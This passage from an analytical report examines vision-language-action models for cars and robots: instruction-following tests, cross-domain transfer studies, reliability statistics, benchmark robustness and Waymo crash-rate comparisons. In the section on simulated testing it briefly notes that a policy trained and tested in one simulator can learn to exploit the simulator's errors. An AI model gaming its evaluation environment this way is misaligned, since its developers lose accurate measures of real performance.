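| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.1% | 1.0% | 11.7% | 0% |
| SimLingo | 7.8% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| LMDrive | 12.2% | 0% | – | – |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the six main models in CARLA, 93.2% of successful runs had no successful partner run. You et al. treat this as the main sign that the models don't reliably follow language, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it mostly reflects how rarely the models completed any instruction to the required standard. If a model had an 8% chance of success on every run, independently of the partner run, 92% of its successes would also lack a successful partner.

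Under that strict standard, a run failed if the car collided, ran a red light or stopped at the wrong angle in a parking space. Under looser rules, Alpamayo 1.5 completed both instructions in 30.7% of the CARLA pairs, although those rules don't always require the car to avoid the behaviour requested in the other run. In AlpaSim, it completed no pairs even under the looser rules.

An open-loop test on recordings from Waymo's benchmark of rare situations gives better evidence that instructions have little effect on the models. The two reference paths in each of 441 pairs were 3.96 metres apart on average, but changing the instruction moved four models' predicted paths by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres. In one of the simulated scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 scored perfectly on progress both when told to keep its lane and when told to change to the left one, but it never completed the lane change. In another,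 it overtook a slow truck that it had been told to stay behind.

You et al. suggest that the training data is the cause, the same concern that led Physical Intelligence to test π0.7 on reversed tasks. Each recorded scene normally comes with one path and one matching instruction, so a model can learn to ignore the instruction. You et al. call this explanation plausible but unproven, since a model may also understand an instruction and fail to carry it out. They recommend training on several different paths from the same starting scene, each with its own instruction. SimLingo already trains on some data of this kind and completed the only successful pair in AlpaSim, but one pair out of 30 is too few to show that the data helped.

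Language2Drive didn't test the systems in Waymo's, Tesla's or Wayve's cars. A robotaxi also gets its route from navigation software and can drive safely without understanding what a passenger says. In the AlpaSim simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 avoided collisions and stayed on the road in every run. Qwen-Drive-1.0 did so in 43.3% of runs, a much weaker result than its developers' description suggests.

### Does knowledge from the web help a car drive?

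The main argument for starting with a VLM is that it can help with rare events. Vanhoucke's Waymo talk, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, lists a barbecue grill falling off a truck, toddlers on the loose and falling trees. No fleet will record enough of each for a model to learn them individually, but the web contains pictures and descriptions of all of them. In Vanhoucke's slides, a VLM given a picture of an overturned car across some streetcar tracks recommended slowing down, watching the emergency workers and considering another route. EMMA slowed for a squirrel, although Waymo had never trained it to detect squirrels.

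These are selected examples, reported without success rates. The squirrel case also doesn't show that the web data was responsible, since a model trained only on driving logs might have learned to slow for any small moving object.

The measured results on ordinary paths are less favourable. Starting from Gemini instead of random weights reduced EMMA's average error on nuScenes by five centimetres, and extra driving data then reduced it by another three. Both gains are small compared with the width of a lane. Waymo also found that EMMA kept improving as it trained on more driving data, up to the full 24 million scenarios, so a company with a large fleet can also get better paths by using more of its own data.

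Average error over ordinary driving is a poor test of how a model handles rare events. Suppose one scene in a thousand contains a hazard, and knowledge from web data reduces the error there from five metres to zero. The average error would fall by only five millimetres, even though the improvement might have prevented a crash.

EMMA's test on temporary road blockages comes closer to measuring the benefit of web pretraining. The fine-tuned model did better than people judging from a single picture when "unsure" counted as a wrong answer, but worse when the researchers excluded unsure cases. Long training on lane mapping beforehand improved the model further, but it added driving knowledge rather than web knowledge. To measure the benefit directly, researchers would have to train the same network with and without web pretraining, give both versions the same driving data, and compare them in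 closed-loop tests on rare events. A single score for a finished model, such as Qwen-Drive's 7.91, can't separate the effect of web pretraining from that of driving data.

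## Does knowledge carry over between driving and handling objects?

Driving companies have recordings of millions of miles, while robot developers are short of data. If a network that had learned to drive needed fewer demonstrations to learn to put a cup in a sink, those recordings would be valuable to robotics.

Driving and handling objects both require perception and common sense (telling what is in a scene and what it implies), prediction of how the scene will change, and motor skill. Perception, common sense and prediction could plausibly carry over between the two tasks, but motor skill is unlikely to.

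### What the two jobs have in common

A self-driving car and a kitchen robot both must work out from camera images what things are, how far away they are and what might be hidden behind them. Both also benefit from knowing that glass breaks and that small children are unpredictable. But most of these models already start from a VLM, so driving data helps only if it teaches something that web images didn't. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that in tests of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, even web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant.

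Prediction also relies on some of the same basic facts in both domains. An object still exists when it is hidden, whether it is a cyclist behind a van or a cup behind a kettle. When a camera moves, nearby objects cross its view faster than distant ones, in a street or in a kitchen. But road users mostly try not to touch each other, so a robot can learn little from driving video about how a shirt folds or how a cup tips when a finger pushes it.

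The motor skills for driving and handling objects differ in almost every respect. A car's path is a line on the ground, while a two-armed robot may need 14 control values 50 times a second. A car on a freeway covers 30 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so its driver has to plan well ahead. A gripper might take a second to cover the same distance, but it has to stop within a few millimetres of the right place.

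Driving means avoiding contact with everything but the road, while handling objects requires touching them with the right force, which camera images barely show. A policy that had learned to avoid all contact would be unable to pick anything up, and one that had learned to push objects aside would be dangerous in traffic. Mistakes are also more serious in driving. A robot that misses a cup can usually try again, and developers can train on its failures, but they can't let a car learn from real collisions, so that practice has to happen in a simulator.

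Some robots have more in common with cars than with robot arms. For example, a robot dog crossing a room has to choose a path, as a car does. Kadam and Parsa's survey includes NavFoM, a navigation model for four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars. The model can use similar outputs for all of them because it only has to choose where they go.

### Xiaomi's test with questions about both

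Xiaomi makes electric cars as well as robots. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), by its Embodied Intelligence Team, presents a VLM with 7 billion parameters that answers questions about both driving and robot tasks. For example, it can mark the point where a robot should grasp a spoon, or say what a pedestrian is likely to do next. The team claims that the two domains "exhibit strong positive transfer and mutually reinforce one another". To test its training method, the team trained the same starting model on different data and averaged the scores over 17 robot benchmarks and 12 driving benchmarks.

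| Extra training | Robot questions | Driving questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot data only | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving data only | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in four stages | 63.7 | 63.4 |

Mixing in driving data raised the robot score by 1.8 points, but mixing in robot data lowered the driving score by 2.2. Measuring transfer strictly would require the same target data in both versions. The team instead kept the total amount of training roughly equal, so the mixed version presumably trained on less data from each domain. That makes the robot gain more encouraging and the driving loss less worrying. However, the team gives no error margins, and differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

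More than half of the gain on robot questions came from the three planning benchmarks, where the average score rose from 44.6 to 50.5. Scores rose by only 0.7 points on questions about where to grasp or place things, and by 1.0 on spatial questions. This fits the idea that driving data helps a model more with reasoning about what happens next than with the details of handling objects. Training on driving data alone cut the grasping and placing score from 38.7 to 26.3, well below the starting model's score.

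The version trained in four stages did best in both domains. It learned first from robot data, then from driving data with the earlier data mixed in, then from written reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning. But no robot-only or driving-only model went through the same four stages, so the 8.2-point improvement on driving over simple mixing could come from the reasoning examples or the reinforcement learning, with no contribution from the robot data.

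The team also fine-tuned MiMo-Embodied to predict paths on Xiaomi's own driving data, where it made smaller errors than Qwen2.5-VL, a general VLM of similar size. The gap was largest on difficult manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes. The team credits its "embodied training paradigm", but the model had already been trained extensively on driving, so this comparison can't show that robot data improved its driving.

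### Qwen-VLA and the missing driving test

Alibaba's *Qwen-VLA* trains one action expert to move robot arms, guide robots through buildings and predict the motion of human hands. The paper lists driving among the tasks that its shared format could represent, but driving data makes up 2.4% of the training mixture and consists only of text questions and answers. This data trains the VLM but does not directly train the action expert.

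The Qwen-VLA paper reports no driving test and no version of the model trained without the driving questions, so it is not evidence that knowledge carries over between driving and handling objects in either direction.

It does provide some evidence on combining navigation with handling objects. Navigation recordings make up 7.5% of the mixture, compared with 74.2% for robot manipulation. Each navigation step has three numbers: movement in two directions across the floor and change in heading. On R2R, a test of following directions through simulated buildings, the final model succeeded in 57.5% of runs, compared with 56.9% for StreamVLN, a specialised navigation model. On the harder RxR test, it succeeded in 59.6%, compared with 52.9% for StreamVLN.

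So a shared model can compete with specialists, but these results compare different systems. The team didn't compare Qwen-VLA with a version trained only on navigation, and acknowledges that training on actions can slightly worsen some navigation results.

The paper's direct comparison of joint and separate training uses two manipulation datasets and no driving data. On data from a one-armed robot, separate training gave a success rate of 62.8%, and joint training gave 63.0% to 63.3%, depending on how the model handled the robots' different action formats. On simulated kitchen tasks with a two-armed humanoid, separate training gave 53.4% and joint training gave 52.1% to 53.2%. Joint training did little harm but had no clear benefit, even though both robots handle objects, so a larger benefit from driving data would be surprising, at least for motor skill.

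Perception looks more promising. Adding general image-and-text data to the training raised the success rate from 51.1% to 56.0% on the humanoid's kitchen tasks and from 81.8% to 86.4% on RoboTwin, a two-armed benchmark. It made almost no difference on two simpler benchmarks. The team describes this data as questions about images, captions and object-location tasks. They don't report the effect of the driving questions separately.

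The Qwen team's later driving model, *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, has its own planning expert, which learns from several datasets, all of them driving data.

### Cosmos 3 as a common base

*Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of Nvidia world models for both robots and vehicles. The models process and generate text, images, video, sound and actions. Their action data come from vehicles, robots, moving cameras and first-person video of people.

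To describe such different bodies in a common format, Nvidia records most movements as changes of pose, where a pose is a position and an orientation:

ΔT_t = (T_(t−1))⁻¹ T_t

T_t is the pose at time t, written as a matrix, and T_(t−1) is the pose one step earlier. Multiplying by the inverse of the earlier pose gives the change relative to the object's earlier position and orientation. The same formula can describe a car that moves 1.5 metres forward and a gripper that moves two millimetres.

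Each change takes nine numbers, three for the movement and six for the rotation. A car needs only one such set. A two-armed robot needs one for its head camera and one for each arm, plus a number for how far each gripper is open, which makes 29 in all. Nvidia therefore gives each domain, k, its own input layer:

z = W_k x + b_k

Here x is the list of action numbers, and z is the longer list that enters the shared network. Training adjusts W_k and b_k using only data from domain k. Another layer of the same kind converts the network's output back into actions for that domain.

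This arrangement lets the shared network learn how a scene changes when a camera moves forward, whether the camera is on a car or a robot. But the separate layers are very simple, so most of the computation for choosing an action still happens in the shared network. Only testing can show whether driving data improves or disrupts that computation.

Nvidia reports that the largest model scored 79.3 on questions about driving, compared with 47.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions about robotics, it scored 57.8 and Gemini scored 58.2. After fine-tuning on robot recordings, a smaller version scored 39.7 at controlling a robot, compared with 28.1 for π0.5. Nvidia's overview of results has no matching score for controlling a car. Because these results compare finished systems, they can't show how the driving data affected robotics performance, or vice versa. Nvidia's additional experiments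 deal with other questions, such as the value of audio data and synthetic video.

The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar video generator from Alibaba. It presents generated street scenes, walks through buildings, and eight kinds of robots copying human demonstrations. The developers conclude that what the model learned about how scenes change "generalizes beyond a single embodiment or scenario family". Their evidence is a set of example videos, each represented by five frames. These show that one network can generate both streets and kitchens, but not whether training on one kind of data improved its results on the other.

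### What companies mean by carry-over

Tesla presents Optimus, its humanoid robot, as an extension of its work on cars. At a company event in 2022, its engineers said that the robot used computer technology from Tesla's cars and the same kind of vision network, but that they had to collect new training data for it. Tesla therefore reused a chip and a network design, which is different from teaching a robot to handle objects using driving recordings. Wayve describes its work as "embodied AI" and has presented driving as a route to other kinds of robots. Neither company is known to have published a comparison of robots trained with and without its driving data.

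The Decoder reports that Nvidia offers Cosmos 3 to developers of both robots and vehicles for interpreting scenes, predicting events and generating training data. But Nvidia has separate model families for driving (Alpamayo) and humanoids (GR00T). The recommended chips, Drive AGX Thor and Jetson AGX Thor, are closely related. The training software is less closely related. AlpaGym is used to practise driving in simulation, and Isaac Sim is used for robots.

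Waymo's EMMA and the Gemini Robotics models both derive from Gemini, so a general model helped both driving and robotics. That doesn't show that Waymo's driving recordings have made any robot better at handling objects. Xiaomi's plans after MiMo-Embodied also list action models for robots and for driving as separate projects.

A company can still build robots faster because it has built cars. It can reuse its data centres, chips, simulation tools and software for finding rare events in huge collections of video. It may also have safety engineers who know how to list hazards, release updates in stages and investigate failures. These methods carry over better than the cars' safety record, since driving safely on freeways is not evidence that a robot can safely carry a pan of hot oil.

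If driving recordings themselves improved robots, companies with large fleets would have a competitive advantage that others could hardly match. But a robot company without any cars can buy much of the benefit from Nvidia if that benefit comes mainly from chips and simulators.

### The experiment that would settle it

A laboratory could test whether driving data helps robots by training three models of the same size on the same robot demonstrations. One would train only on the demonstrations, another would add driving data, and the third would add an equal amount of unrelated video. All three would make the same number of passes over the robot data, so that the additions didn't dilute it. Comparing the driving version with the robot-only version would measure the transfer gain. Comparing it with the unrelated-video version would show whether the gain depends on driving data or whether any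 extra video would produce it.

The laboratory should repeat this experiment with different amounts of robot data, because data from other domains helps most when demonstrations are scarce. It should also record separately whether the robot chose the right object, predicted the scene correctly and completed the grasp. If driving data improved only the choice of object, perception would have carried over but not motor skill. The laboratory could test whether robot data helps cars by swapping the roles of the two domains and running closed-loop driving tests.

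When success rates are near 50%, each model needs about 800 trials for a difference of five percentage points to be twice its standard error. At two minutes per trial, that takes around 27 hours of robot time per model, which a large company could easily afford. Training the models would probably cost much more.

MiMo-Embodied's comparison comes closest to this design, but it measured answers to questions rather than performance on physical tasks. These can differ, since a model that correctly points to a cup's handle can still drop the cup when it controls a robot.

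## How reliable are robot models when conditions change?

A robot that puts a cup in the sink 96 times out of 100 may still not be ready to work in a kitchen. That depends on how many steps its job has and how closely the kitchen resembles the place where its developers tested it.

### Small errors over a long job

If a robot completes each step of a job with probability p, and failures are independent, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. At 96% per step, it would finish a 20-step job about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). To finish that job 96% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.8% of the time. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers that has not yet been peer-reviewed, gives the example of a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps but would finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. Benchmarks rarely show this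 problem because they stop at roughly five subtasks in a row.

Errors also add up when the jobs are short. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day with a 99% success rate fails 100 times a day. That may be tolerable if each failure drops a bracket back into a bin, but not if it drops a glass.

Robots that can detect their mistakes can finish long jobs much more often. If the robot detects every failed step and gets one retry with a 96% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.04² = 99.84%, and it finishes the 20-step job about 97% of the time. If it detects only half of its failures, it finishes about 66% of the time. Google's planner can track a task's progress, which matters for detecting failures, but it is still wrong about that progress in more than 40% of video frames.

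In practice, failures aren't independent. A policy that learned by imitation may have only seen cups that were upright, so once it has tipped one over, it is in a situation its recordings don't cover and is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in 2010. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step while the situation is still familiar, and suppose the robot gets every step wrong after its first error. The chance that step t goes wrong is then 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is at most εt. Over T steps, the expected number of errors is at most

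ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

so it can grow with the square of the job's length. With ε = 0.04 and T = 20, the exact expected number is 6.6 errors, compared with 0.8 if the errors were independent. Training on recordings of people correcting a robot's mistakes helps because it makes more of these situations familiar.

### What 18 successes in 20 can show

If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its observed success rate is 90%, but its true rate could be quite different. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. One that works well for small tests is the Wilson interval:

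[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 out of 20, the interval runs from 70% to 97%. So the robot might fail three times in ten or only once in 33. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. (The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives an upper limit of 103% for 18 out of 20, which is impossible.)

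Many studies on real robots run only 10 to 20 trials per task, according to *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*. Of the papers it covers, only 16.7% report confidence intervals or something comparable, and 57.9% report success rate as their only main measure. A robot that bangs dishes against the sink can have the same success rate as one that handles them gently, because success rate only measures whether the robot completed the task.

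A robot that never fails in testing may still fail in use. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. RL-100, a research system that learns from demonstrations and then from trial and error, succeeded in all 1,000 trials across eight tasks and ran a juice stand in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing. This is much stronger evidence than most robot papers offer, but the upper limit on the average failure rate for those tasks is still about 0.3%, which could still mean 30 failures a day at 10,000 attempts a day. Showing that rarer events, such as fatal car crashes, don't happen at a dangerous rate takes an enormous amount of driving.

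A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, and it applies to future trials only if they resemble the ones in the test. Two thousand trials in one laboratory kitchen would measure the success rate in that kitchen precisely, but the rate in a different kitchen could be far outside the interval.

### Google's figures for Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

Google DeepMind published success rates for 11 tasks when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells customer-service software, lists them all. The same version of the model controlled every robot.

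| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |
| Apollo 2 using its whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
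| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |

Screwing in a bulb is harder than unscrewing one because the robot has to keep the bulb aligned while turning it. Utomo also concludes that hands with more joints did worse at fine work than simple grippers. That may be true, but the hands and grippers performed different tasks, so these figures can't confirm it.

All five results for the five-fingered hands are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with Google running 25, 50 or 100 trials of each task. If it ran 25, the 95% interval is 75% to 98% for unscrewing the bulb and 20% to 55% for screwing it in. The difference between those two tasks is clearly real, but the order of the four hardest tasks could easily be due to chance.

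The robot scored low on tasks it had been trained to do. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google specifically trained the model for every task in its launch video, including screwing in a bulb and tying a rubbish bag. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal and said that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

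Another Google test helps show where failures come from. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, scored 60.0% when it directed a VLA on a real robot and 74.0% when it directed a person steering a robot by remote control. Utomo suggests that the person made up for unclear instructions and recovered from bad grasps. A more dexterous VLA might close much of the 14-point gap, but even with a human operator the planner was 26 points below a perfect score, so better motor control alone won't make the system reliable.

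Changing the robot's body also makes success less likely. Google DeepMind's model card reports results for its on-device model on two robots that were new to the model. With the most training data tested, the model succeeded 75.6% of the time on Dexmate and 53.3% on the SO101, compared with 33.3% and 6.7% for the previous version. Despite this large improvement, a robot that fails a quarter to a half of the time still needs someone to watch it.

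Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Google tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks, with success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task. If these are relative gains, a task whose success rate doubled started at 50% or lower, and one that improved by 30% started at 77% or lower. A task that doubled from 36% to 72% would still fail 28% of the time.

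The best-known figure for 2.5 is Apollo 2's 96% success rate at sorting brackets into trays in Mercedes-Benz factories. Published accounts omit the number of trials and what counted as a success, such as one correctly placed bracket or one correctly filled tray. If a tray holds 20 brackets and the robot placed 96% of brackets correctly, only about 44% of trays would be free of errors, and workers would have to check them all. If 96% of trays were correct, the robot placed about 99.8% of brackets correctly, which would be far more useful.

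Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes the robot as able to correct deviations without human intervention, but does not state how often a person stepped in. The article also implies that the 96% applies to all 200 tasks, but that figure comes only from the bracket sorting.

Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, said that the models improved greatly over a few weeks of further training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory, according to Infobae. That is encouraging, because robots often do worse outside the laboratory, but the site was known and the team had prepared for the task.

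That preparation may be the main reason for the high score. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, Parada says developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many things, and Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult. Some research suggests that developers can get closer to 100% by working on one task at a time. In the CLIFT project, researchers retrained Google's on-device model on its own failures and reported near-perfect results on several tasks after two rounds. But if every new site needs this kind of retraining, a general model saves its users less work than they might expect.

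### Why 98% on LIBERO can become 0%

LIBERO, the most common test of VLAs, is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Several recent models average above 98%, and *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns that the remaining differences of about two points may come from random variation between training runs or details of the test software. Strong models score only about 40% to 55% on RoboCasa, which has more varied scenes, so near-perfect scores on LIBERO don't mean that object handling is solved.

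In October 2025, two groups of researchers released altered versions of the LIBERO benchmark to test whether models that scored well on it could handle changed conditions. LIBERO-Plus changes seven things, including object positions, the camera angle, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. In its tests, modest changes to the camera or starting pose could cut success from 95% to below 30%. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to 0% in the paper's "generalised" setting.

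Such a steep fall is possible because the original LIBERO tests models in almost the same layouts as the demonstrations. Suppose a cup is always within 2 cm of the same spot, and the gripper can be 3 cm off target and still pick it up. A policy that always moves to that spot, without using the camera, scores 100%. If someone then moves the cup 10 cm, the same policy scores 0%. The original test can't distinguish this policy from one that finds the cup in the image and reaches for it. LIBERO-PRO reports this kind of behaviour in real models, which kept making the grasping movement after an irrelevant object had replaced the target.

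Camera changes can cause failures even when the policy does use the images. For example, a policy might learn to reach forward 30 cm when a cup is in the middle of the picture. That rule works only while the camera stays in place, because even a slight tilt shifts every object in the picture when nothing on the table has moved.

Rewording the instructions in LIBERO-Plus made little difference to performance, but further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. LIBERO-PRO similarly found that models behaved the same way even when given corrupted instructions or meaningless text. A model that ignores language will pass any rewording test, so a better test changes which action is correct. Physical Intelligence did this when it told π0.7 to put the dishes in the trash, and Language2Drive did it with pairs of driving instructions.

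These results apply to models from 2025 fine-tuned on LIBERO's narrow set of demonstrations. The same networks might depend less on memorised layouts after more varied training. LIBERO-Plus found that training on many altered scenes made a model much more robust. But that model had practised with the kinds of changes in the test, so its score would be weaker evidence of how it handles unanticipated changes.

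### Blind and distributed tests on real robots

The person running a test on a real robot can also affect the result, so Wang and colleagues ran their trials blind. Their software tests models in groups of about four to eight, and operators rest between groups because tired people reset scenes less carefully. Wang and colleagues say the protocol separates running the robot from judging the outcome, but the operator who runs each trial also records whether it succeeded. Having someone else judge each trial from video would separate the two jobs more fully.

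Every laboratory has its own objects, lighting and definition of success, a problem that blinding doesn't solve. RoboArena (Atreya et al., 2025) addresses this by comparing policies in many places. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot, built around a Franka arm, but chose their own scenes and tasks. In each comparison, an evaluator ran two policies on the same task without knowing which was which, then recorded which did better. The first study included more than 600 comparisons among seven policies.

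Methods for ranking chess players can turn these results into a single list. In the Bradley–Terry model, each policy has a score s, and the probability that policy A beats policy B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A wins three of four comparisons with B, the best estimate of s_A − s_B is ln 3, or about 1.1. We can also use the scores that best fit all the results to compare two policies that were never tested against each other, as long as both were tested against some of the same policies.

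Atreya and colleagues report that RoboArena ranked policies more accurately than conventional testing at one site. Developers also can't easily tune a model to the test, because they don't know what the next evaluator will ask for. RoboArena's blinding is especially important because some of its creators have helped build policies that it ranks.

However, a ranking doesn't show whether any policy is good enough to use. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time can rank first if the others succeed 10% of the time. Buyers also need to know the success rate on their own task. RoboArena's results come from one type of robot.

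### Testing in simulation and in generated video

Tests on real robots are slow, and someone has to reset the objects after every attempt. Simulators can run thousands of trials overnight, with the same starting positions for each model. But *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* concludes that scores on standard simulated benchmarks such as LIBERO only weakly predict performance on real robots, unless developers calibrate the simulator to a particular physical set-up.

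SimplerEnv calibrates its simulation to two real robot set-ups by matching the images and the way the arms move, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. But it doesn't support policies that use a wrist camera, as many now do, and later research found that it failed to predict the performance of recent general-purpose VLAs. Another simulator, REALM, adds controlled changes to the scene and pairs simulated tests with real ones, so researchers can check whether the same changes reduce performance in both.

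A strong correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't mean that the simulated rates are accurate. If three models score 20%, 40% and 60% in simulation and 50%, 60% and 70% on the real robot, the correlation is perfect, but the simulator underestimates success by 10 to 30 points. Developers can still use it to choose the best model, but not to estimate how often the real robot will fail. In Google's planner tests, ER 2 scored 42.9% with a simulated VLA and 60.0% with a real one, according to Utomo, while its predecessor scored 37.4% and 48.6%. The newer planner did better in both settings, but both planners scored much lower with the simulated VLA.

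World models let researchers test policies without building a 3D simulation by hand. The policy outputs a movement, the world model generates video of what would happen next, and that video becomes the policy's next input. In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported testing eight versions of its Gemini Robotics policy this way with its video generator, Veo, and checking the results against more than 1,600 real trials on five tasks. The company found that the generated tests predicted which versions would do better in both ordinary and altered scenes.

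The main risk is that generated video can look realistic but get the physics wrong. If a gripper closes beside a cup and the video shows the cup rising anyway, the policy is credited with a grasp that would have failed. Such errors are most likely where objects touch, which is also where Gemini Robotics 2 performed worst.

Training and testing a policy in the same simulator creates a further risk, because the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon model created thousands of simulated trials from a single scene recorded with real cameras. Infobae reports that the model also helped researchers find the causes of failures and test improvements, both in simulation and on physical robots. The physical tests are essential for detecting this problem. If a change raises success in simulation from 70% to 85% but makes no difference on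 the real robot, the policy may only have become better at exploiting the simulator.

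## What do the road records show?

Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public streets, so their crash records are the best evidence so far of how systems built around large learned models perform outside tests. But serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, which limits what can be concluded from the records.

### How many miles are enough?

The 3/n limit for robot trials without a failure also applies to miles without a crash. If crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn), and the 95% upper limit is the value of λ that makes this chance 5%:

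e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a single death. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety.

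The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, which makes the required distance about 273 million miles. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.99, according to Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists*, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles. At the 2025 rate, a single death raises the requirement from 273 million miles to about 431 million.

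By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths. The company says it has too few miles to compare death rates. The national rate is also the wrong comparison, because it includes freeways and fast rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city surface streets.

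Injuries are much more common than deaths. At the 2013 rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives only about 4 million miles, so Waymo's injury figures are much more informative than its figures on deaths.

### Waymo's crash rates

Tsui's slide gives crash reductions of 92%, 83% and 82% through December 2025, and a Waymo update for the same period shows which type of crash each figure refers to. Waymo (2026) published figures through March, and the company's safety page now has figures through June. Each figure compares Waymo's cars with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

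| Data through | Driverless miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Any reported injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170 million+ | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | 220 million+ | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths is based on very few crashes. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. If Waymo had three, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. The advantage is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but the rise from 92% to 95% means little. The injury figure is firmer because it is based on more crashes, about 183 for Waymo compared with about 1,024 expected for human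 drivers.

Waymo avoids some kinds of crash much better than others. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can usually avoid hitting the one ahead, but it can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it.

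### Who is the human driver?

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. A human crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

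Waymo then adjusts for location, since some streets are more dangerous than others. The adjusted human rate is

B = Σ wᵢrᵢ

where rᵢ is the human crash rate in area i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area. To take an invented example, suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, the city's average is 2.8. But if Waymo does 70% of its driving there, the fair comparison is 4.8. A Waymo rate of 2.8 would look merely average without the adjustment and 42% better with it.

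The other main adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so each reported crash represents about 1.47 actual ones (1/0.68). Waymo applies this correction to the human injury rate. Without it, by my arithmetic from Waymo's published rates, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably understates its advantage there.

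The benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. That suits an estimate of what happens when Waymo's cars replace average traffic, but it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, came closer to that comparison using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, reductions nearly as large as those relative to all cars.

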